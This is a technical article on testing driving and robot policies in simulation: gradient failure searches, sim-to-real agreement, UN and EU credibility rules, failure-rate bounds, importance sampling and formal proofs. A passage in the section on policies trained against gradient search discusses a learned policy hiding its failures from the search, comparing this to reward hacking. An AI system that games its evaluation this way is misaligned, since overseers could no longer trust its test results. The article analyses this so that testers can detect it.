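√(Σ (∂J/∂mᵢ · σᵢ)²)

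In the original car example, a 10% loss of braking reduced the gap by 0.2 m. If a crash is about as sensitive to braking, a change of that size might eliminate a 5 cm overlap but probably not a 1 m overlap. This forecast doesn't account for thresholds like the one that switched the brakes on, so it can be used to choose which failures to rerun first but can't replace the reruns.

**One check is whether a competent driver could have avoided the failure.** KING did this with a rule-based expert, and STRIVE with a second search. Similarly, the new UN rules require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

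For robot arms, a scripted demonstration that knows every object's exact position can serve as the expert. But it runs in the same simulator, so a scenario that looks impossible may be impossible only there. On the can task, the benchmark skipped 22 scenes because its scripted demonstration had failed. Zhou and colleagues found artifacts in 16 of them, and when they limited the separation speed, 13 demonstrations succeeded.

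Testing a random sample of the remaining failures on hardware, rather than the most spectacular ones, shows how many are real. The tests should also include scenarios that the simulator rated safe, to check for missed failures. Small samples reveal little. For example, RADIUM's 20 trials per policy were too few to establish the size of the improvement.

The real starting positions have to match the simulated ones. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) overlaid the simulated scene on the live camera image so that an operator could move the real objects into place. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was at least 0.897 in its larger simulations.

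### CriticalScenes: from 1,060 attempts to 188 scenarios

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, turned recorded city driving into collision courses for training and testing. They reconstructed 53 scenes with Gaussian splatting, which let them move a recorded car to a new path and render the camera images again. The number of scenarios fell at each stage:

| Stage | Scenarios left | Share of the previous stage |
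|---|---|---|
| Attempted interactions | 1,060 | |
| Feasible path for the threatening car | 979 | 92.4% |
| Selected for variety | 259 | 26.5% |
| Accepted after rendering and quality checks | 188 | 72.6% |

For each attempt, the program picked a conflict point that the recorded car would reach 5 to 15 seconds later. It looked for a starting position from which another car could drive there at 15 to 30 km/h and arrive at the same time. A path planner that respects a car's turning limits computed the route. If the planner found no route, the program could place a stationary car in the way. The program excluded most rear-end situations because they don't require the tested car to take evasive action.

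A reconstructed car looks wrong from angles that the original cameras didn't record, so the program also discarded cars without enough coverage of the angles the new scenario needed.

Each scenario also had to be avoidable. The planner computed either a swerve that starts about 25 m before the conflict or a braking maneuver that stops short of it. It rejected moving head-on threats that no swerve could avoid.

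The largest cut, from 979 scenarios to 259, was made to keep the set varied, not to remove infeasible scenarios. The final 188 are 18% of the attempts, so this figure understates the share that were valid. After rendering, a neural network repaired damaged images, and the program checked the geometry and whether a detector could still recognize the threatening car. People then removed scenes with severe visual faults that the automatic checks had missed.

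The detector check is most convincing at close range. One driving system, SparseDrive, detected the threatening car in 99.5% of unobstructed views at 5 to 15 m but only 71.8% at 25 to 35 m. At the longer distance, either the detector or the renderer could have caused a miss. Comparing detection rates for unaltered cars at the same distance would help identify which one did.

An accepted scenario is a usable test but not yet a failure, because no policy was driving when the program created it. Theocharous and colleagues later fine-tuned two driving systems on 100 of the scenarios and tested them in NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that uses a different reconstruction method. The collision rate of one system, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, so its improvement did not depend on the renderer that produced the training images.

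The other system, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%. However, on 20 held-out scenarios, the share of its planned paths that hit something within three seconds fell from 9.6% to 3.6%. In that test, the plans did not affect the system's later inputs, so the result predicted closed-loop driving poorly.

CriticalScenes does not fully model vehicle dynamics. The threatening cars' paths are still mostly believable, because a turn with a 10 m radius at 30 km/h requires 6.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which dry tires can usually deliver. The tested car's escape route is less certain when the car swerves at higher speeds.

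### How well simulated results predict real ones

Many recent studies run the same policies in simulation and on a robot, then report the correlation between the two sets of success rates. Correlation measures whether the rates rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If every simulated rate were half the real one, the correlation would still be 1.

Hickok ran five policies on a low-cost robot arm and in a simulated copy of it. The ranking was identical, but the simulator overstated success by 9 to 31 percentage points. Simulators can also understate success. On a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials but in only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.88, even though the first two policies failed only in simulation.

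Precise tasks tend to be harder to simulate. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks and 0.74 after adding three precision tasks. On one of those, placing glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and never in simulation.

Good agreement between simulation and reality in one setup doesn't guarantee it in another. Hickok cites a new test that compared SIMPLER, a well-known simulator for evaluating policies, with 1,115 real runs of five policies. The simulated and real rankings agreed only weakly.

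Learned world models can score very well on such comparisons. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the correlation across six policies was 0.983. The model predicted a video of the rest of each attempt from the first observation and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged whether the robot had succeeded. This tests whether the model predicts the result of given actions, but not whether a policy would choose the same actions if it saw the model's images.

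Simulators may predict safety violations much less accurately than task success. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies in four settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs of each combination. The policies had to retrieve objects or open a drawer without dropping things or knocking them over. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The real robot showed the same unsafe behavior, such as knocking an object over before opening the drawer, but not at the predicted rate.

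With only twelve combinations, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.6, even if the combinations are independent. Some of the disagreement may also come from the measurement, because the real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a human operator judged the real violations while a program judged the simulated ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high correlation for success as evidence that simulated safety failures are real.

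Even equal failure rates in simulation and reality would not confirm individual failures. If a policy fails in 3 of 10 scenarios in reality and in 3 different ones in simulation, the rates match but none of the simulated failures is real. Testers need to know what share of simulated failures recurs in the same scenario on hardware. That share is probably lower for failures found by an optimizer than for those found in ordinary tests, and none of these studies started from failures found by an optimizer.

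### What UN and EU rules require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and their evidence can include tests in validated virtual environments (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They must also show that every test environment, including virtual tools, meets strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

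The regulation is not yet final. According to a United Nations (2026) notice, the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of being notified.

The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and on-road monitoring than on fixed pass-fail tests. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained this in the minutes accompanying GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The draft guidance covers simulation credibility but adds no new obligations.

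The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026, sets EU rules for assessing simulations. The 2022 text bases the assessment on a simulation's capabilities, its accuracy, the correctness of its code and data, its users' competence, and its fitness for purpose. Manufacturers have to estimate numerical errors, including those from the time step and from solvers that stop early. They also have to use a sensitivity analysis to find the most influential parameters, and validate the simulation against physical tests. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has published technical guidance on the assessment, and UN rules on driver assistance contain a similar annex.

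A differentiable simulator could supply much of the required sensitivity analysis cheaply, though not for thresholds.

Regulators are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a recent UN workshop left questions unresolved, including how to define levels of credibility and how to handle uncertainties and safety margins.

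## Judging what a test result proves

A test report can claim that a policy can fail, that it fails at a certain rate, or that it is safe. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook, cover searching for failures, estimating their probability and formal proof as separate topics. The three claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Contribution of a gradient search |
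|---|---|---|
| The policy can fail | One confirmed failure | The failure itself |
| It fails this often | Random draws from a stated distribution of scenarios, or weighted draws from another one | Places where the weighted draws should concentrate |
| It is safe | A proof or a low enough failure rate, in a model that matches reality | Counterexamples, if it finds any |

A confirmed failure proves the first claim no matter how the tester found the failure, provided that a finite rollout can violate the requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which forbid a bad event, from liveness properties, which require a good one. A collision immediately violates a safety property such as "never touch another car". A liveness property such as "eventually reach the goal" needs a deadline before a finite rollout can violate it, because the robot might otherwise still arrive later.

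The claim that a system is safe also depends on evidence from outside the tests. For example, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* that EU approval rules require manufacturers to maintain a safety management system.

### How often the policy fails

To estimate a failure rate, the tester first states a distribution of scenarios and then draws from it at random. Suppose 1,000 independent draws produce no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.3%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, or roughly 3/n for n draws. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise it to 0.47%. (Corso and colleagues use a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but it gives a much looser bound of 4.3% for the same 1,000 safe rollouts.)

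Showing that a policy fails less than once in 100,000 scenarios takes about 300,000 rollouts without a failure. At 0.70 seconds each, as in *RADIUM*'s highway task, that is 58 hours of computing.

The same arithmetic applies to driving on real roads. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a failure. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but the calculation allows no deaths and assumes that the software stays the same.

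The bound applies only to newly drawn scenarios. If engineers use 1,000 scenarios to repair a policy and it then passes all of them, they can't claim a failure rate below 0.3%, because they fitted the policy to those scenarios.

A failure rate applies only to the stated distribution. For the walking robot that falls if a sideways push is above 5 or below −4, raising the standard deviation of the pushes from 1 to 1.2 makes falls about 14 times as frequent. In traffic simulation, Rahmani and colleagues note that rule-based driver models have difficulty reproducing the full range of individual behavior. A failure rate measured with such models may be too low even if the simulator's physics is perfect.

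### Correcting for a search with weights

Random draws spend most of their rollouts on safe scenarios. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution q in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for this. If p₀ is the stated distribution, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N)·Σ p₀(φᵢ)/q(φᵢ)

where N is the number of draws and the sum covers only those that fail.

Suppose a gradient search has found that the robot falls to the right, so the tester draws 1,000 pushes from a normal distribution centered on 5, with a standard deviation of 1. About half of them topple the robot. The estimated failure rate is about 2.9 in 10 million, with an apparent error of about 8%. The true rate is about 110 times higher, because most falls are to the left and happen at pushes below −4, which the tester's distribution almost never produces.

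*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) calls this kind of error especially dangerous because the estimate is too low and the error can't be detected from the data. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) finds the same risk in general-purpose methods for estimating the probability of rare events.

If gradient searches from many starting points find both kinds of fall, the tester can center half of the draws on −4 and half on 5. The estimate is then close to the true rate of 3.2 in 100,000, with an error of about 10%. Plain random sampling would need about 3 million draws for that precision. But the estimate would still leave out a third kind of fall that no search has found.

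Long rollouts make the weights harder to control, because a scenario's weight is a product of one ratio per time step, so a few draws can end up with almost all the weight. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let q depend on the current state and got more accurate estimates than the baselines on four systems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that even when the estimate is correct on average, it is hard to say how much to trust it after a small number of simulations.

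### When a search finds nothing

Suppose 1,000 gradient searches find no failures. If their starting scenarios were drawn independently from the stated distribution, the 1,000 first rollouts give the usual 0.3% bound on the failure rate. Later rollouts don't tighten this bound, because the search chose their scenarios. If the starting scenarios weren't random draws, the searches give no bound.

A search that finds no failures still provides some evidence that a policy is reliable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observe that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails, since a million trials have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure. A strong search might find such a rare failure, so it is reassuring when one doesn't, but it is hard to know whether a search was strong.

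Even with correct gradients, a search can miss a failure because it has too few starting points. If 2% of starting scenarios lead to the failure, 50 searches have a 36% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 149 searches. A search can also miss a failure that its objective doesn't measure. For example, minimizing the distance to other cars doesn't push the policy toward running a red light at an empty intersection.

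Testers sometimes report coverage, which measures how well the scenarios they tried fill the space of possible scenarios. One measure in Corso and colleagues' survey is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no tested scenario. But even trying every combination of one high and one low value for 20 parameters takes about a million rollouts, and for the 160 parameters of *KING*'s simplest attack it would take about 10⁴⁸.

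Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed automatic checks for gradient searches that fail without anyone noticing. They worked mainly with image classifiers, but each of the six problems they list could also occur in a simulator:

| Problem | Warning sign | Possible case in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | The policy brakes only above a threshold |
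| Unstable objective | Tiny random changes alter it by 10% or more on average | The robot makes repeated contact with rough ground |
| Discarded success | The search passed through a failure but returned a later, safe input | The program saves only the last scenario |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | The time limit was too short |
| Poor substitute | The attack works on a substitute model but not on the real target | The search ran in a learned world model |
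| Dead end | The search fails even without limits on the changes | Another car can't cause a crash even when it is free to ram the tested car |

The discarded successes came from a common programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the four most-used Python libraries for attacking classifiers. They also caution that a search can pass all six checks and still miss a failure that a stronger search would find.

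### Image classifiers that hid their gradients

Search results have misled researchers who study image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people barely notice, yet the classifier chooses the wrong label. Researchers usually find these images by gradient search, and many have proposed defenses against them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by making the gradients useless to an attacker. Some contained steps with no useful derivative, others added randomness, and others ran such long computations that the gradients vanished or exploded. Attacks designed for these problems broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

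One defense, called thermometer encoding, replaced each color value with a row of ones and zeros. A value of 0.66 became six ones and four zeros. Small changes in color usually leave the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The defense's developers had designed their own attack for it, which left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. ("Contacts from distance" uses the same trick for robots.)

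The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on attacked images. Its accuracy was 80% under their attack but only 30% under the new one, lower than with adversarial training alone. The original results had contained a clue that the developers' attack was too weak. Images designed to fool a different classifier had reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attack with full access to the defended classifier should have reduced it further.

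Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs:

- A single large gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than gradient attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails sometimes.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

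A defense can avoid all five signs and still depend on hidden gradients, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). Its example defense adds random noise inside the network, which improved accuracy under ordinary attacks but reduced it when the attacker averaged the gradient over the noise.

Carlini and colleagues recommend designing attacks for the specific defense, including at least one gradient-free attack, and checking that doubling the number of iterations doesn't find more failures. They also suggest testing a new attack on a deliberately broken model, much like planting a fault in a driving policy. Researchers were slow to adopt such advice, and Pintor and colleagues cite 13 later defenses that also had flawed evaluations.

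Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which, Square Attack, needs no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its diversity, fixed settings and automatic checks for convergence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many models that had seemed robust did much worse under AutoAttack.

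The old mistakes still occur, however. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defense called Sabre that failed after a correction to one line of code. In Sabre's original evaluation, 100 gradient steps had done less damage than a single step, and its developers had not tried a gradient-free attack.

### Policies trained against a gradient search

A driving policy could develop the same problem by accident. If engineers train it on the failures that a gradient search finds, the policy can improve either by driving more safely or by making its failures harder for the search to find. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) mentions a comparison with reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well in a way its designers didn't want. This isn't inevitable, since Athalye and colleagues found no hidden gradients in the standard form of adversarial training.

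*KING*'s direct path doesn't differentiate the policy, so a flat policy gradient can't block it. Training could still exploit the path's omission of the policy's reaction. In the car-following example with k = 2.5, the search makes no progress because that reaction cancels every step. But the lead car could cause a crash by braking at 10 m/s² only between 1 and 2 seconds into the run.

No published work appears to test for hidden gradients in driving or robot policies trained this way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that training against a gradient-based attack made control policies more robust. ("Masked" here refers to choosing which parts of the state to attack, not to hidden gradients.) Such gains need checking with a black-box search.

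The closest evidence comes from image classifiers again. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained one network conventionally and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct label. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Attack | Conventional training | Reinforcement learning |
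|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 5% | 56% |
| Stronger gradient attack from AutoAttack | 15% | 17% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 12% | 12% |
| Images made to fool the conventional network | 6% | 8% |
| Images made to fool the reinforcement-learning network | 48% | 49% |

Attack settings appear to differ between the first three rows, so only comparisons within each row are reliable. The last two rows come from a single experiment and are the clearest. The network trained by reinforcement learning got 49% of the images right when the attack used its own gradients, but only 8% when the attack used the other network's. It was almost as easy to fool as the other network, but its own gradients were less useful for finding images that fooled it.

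Nobody had trained this network to resist attacks, so reinforcement learning alone may hide gradients. That could matter for robots, because many of their policies come from reinforcement learning. But the result may not carry over from classifying a photograph, which is a single decision, to driving, where a policy makes hundreds in a row. Longer training may also explain some of the effect, because this network made 2,000 passes through the data and the conventional one made 100.

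Zou and colleagues got their most robust network by adding adversarial training to reinforcement learning. It did better than a network given conventional adversarial training, even under Square Attack, so some of the improvement was probably real. But it scored 47% on images made with its own gradients and 23% on images made with the other network's gradients. Attacks that used its own gradients therefore still missed some of its failures.

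The repaired policies in *KING* and *RADIUM* also crashed less often in scenarios that no gradient search had produced, so the repairs did more than hide the policies' gradients. Handwritten and random scenarios may still miss a rare failure. A better test would be to run new gradient and black-box searches on the policy before and after the repair. If the gradient search found failures much less often after the repair, but the black-box search found them about as often as before, hidden gradients would be the likely explanation.

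### Comparing search methods fairly

A comparison of search methods can mislead even if every failure they find is real. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 102 attacks on nine image classifiers and scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. When a baseline performs poorly, the cause may therefore be its implementation rather than the method itself.

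Each method should get the same computing time on the same hardware. Cinà and colleagues count both forward and backward passes, but these can take very different amounts of time in a simulator. *RADIUM*'s comparison, for example, gave each method the same number of rollouts, which favored the gradient method. The black-box method should also be allowed to run its rollouts in parallel.

The tester should try the same number of settings, such as step sizes, for each method, using scenarios that don't count toward the final result. All methods also need the same failure objective and the same limits on the scenario, or the comparison may measure the quality of the objective.

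The baselines should include random search, because it shows how easy the task is, as it did for *KING*'s routes with one attacking car.

Several random seeds are necessary because most searches involve chance. If a method averages 80% success on 80 routes, two runs with different seeds can easily differ by five routes, or 6 percentage points.

The tester should count avoidable failures separately, because a method can reach a high crash rate mostly with unavoidable crashes.

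Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on each input separately, because averages can hide useful information. If black-box search repeatedly succeeds in scenarios where gradient search fails, it is worth rechecking the gradients.

When testers are judging the policy rather than the search methods, they should ignore the time limits and combine the failures from every method. Athalye and colleagues argue that a classifier doesn't become more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

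### Proving that no failure exists

Reachability analysis, a form of formal verification, computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach, then checks whether that set contains any failure states.

In the car-following example with k = 0.5, suppose the lead car can brake at any rate b₀ from 0 to 4 m/s² in the first second and any rate b₁ from 0 to 2 m/s² in the next. The final gap is 10 − 1.5·b₀ − b₁, which has a minimum of 2 m when both rates are at their maximum, so no combination causes a crash within the three seconds.

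A real simulator has no such formula, so a program might follow the range of each quantity from step to step:

1. After one second, the closing speed is between 0 and 4 m/s, so the policy brakes at 0 to 2 m/s².
2. After two seconds, the closing speed is at least 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 m/s and at most 4 + 2 − 0 = 6 m/s. The gap is between 6 and 10 m.
3. After three seconds, the gap is between 6 − 6 = 0 m and 10 + 2 = 12 m.

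The smallest possible gap is 2 m, but the program can't rule out contact because it combines the highest closing speed with the weakest braking, which never occur together. More sophisticated methods track which values can occur together, but their bounds are usually still somewhat loose and can get looser with every step. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. A gradient search can then look for an actual failure.

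Even a successful proof holds only for the model, the ranges and the period it covers. In the worst case above, the run ends with a gap of 2 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, and the cars touch one second later.

The largest system that formal methods can handle today depends on the neural network, the number of state variables, the length of the run and how much slack is acceptable. Methods that divide the state space into a grid quickly reach their limit as variables are added. With 100 intervals per variable, one car in the four-variable bicycle model needs 100 million cells, which fit into about a gigabyte of memory. Two cars need 10¹⁶ cells, or about 80 million gigabytes. Methods that follow ranges instead of using a grid can handle more variables, but they introduce slack.

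Most learned policies are still too large for a complete proof. Barrier certificates are functions that separate a system's reachable states from the unsafe ones, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* describes validation with them as limited in scalability for real-world systems. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, a Stanford thesis, calls formal methods intractable in the high-dimensional spaces where most autonomous systems operate.

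Policies that use cameras are also hard to prove safe. Carlini and colleagues explain that proofs about image classifiers usually cover only small changes to a specific set of images. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so a proof can't cover them all. However, engineers can sometimes prove that a simple emergency-braking rule is safe if the distances it receives are correct, and they can use searches to test the complete policy, including its perception.
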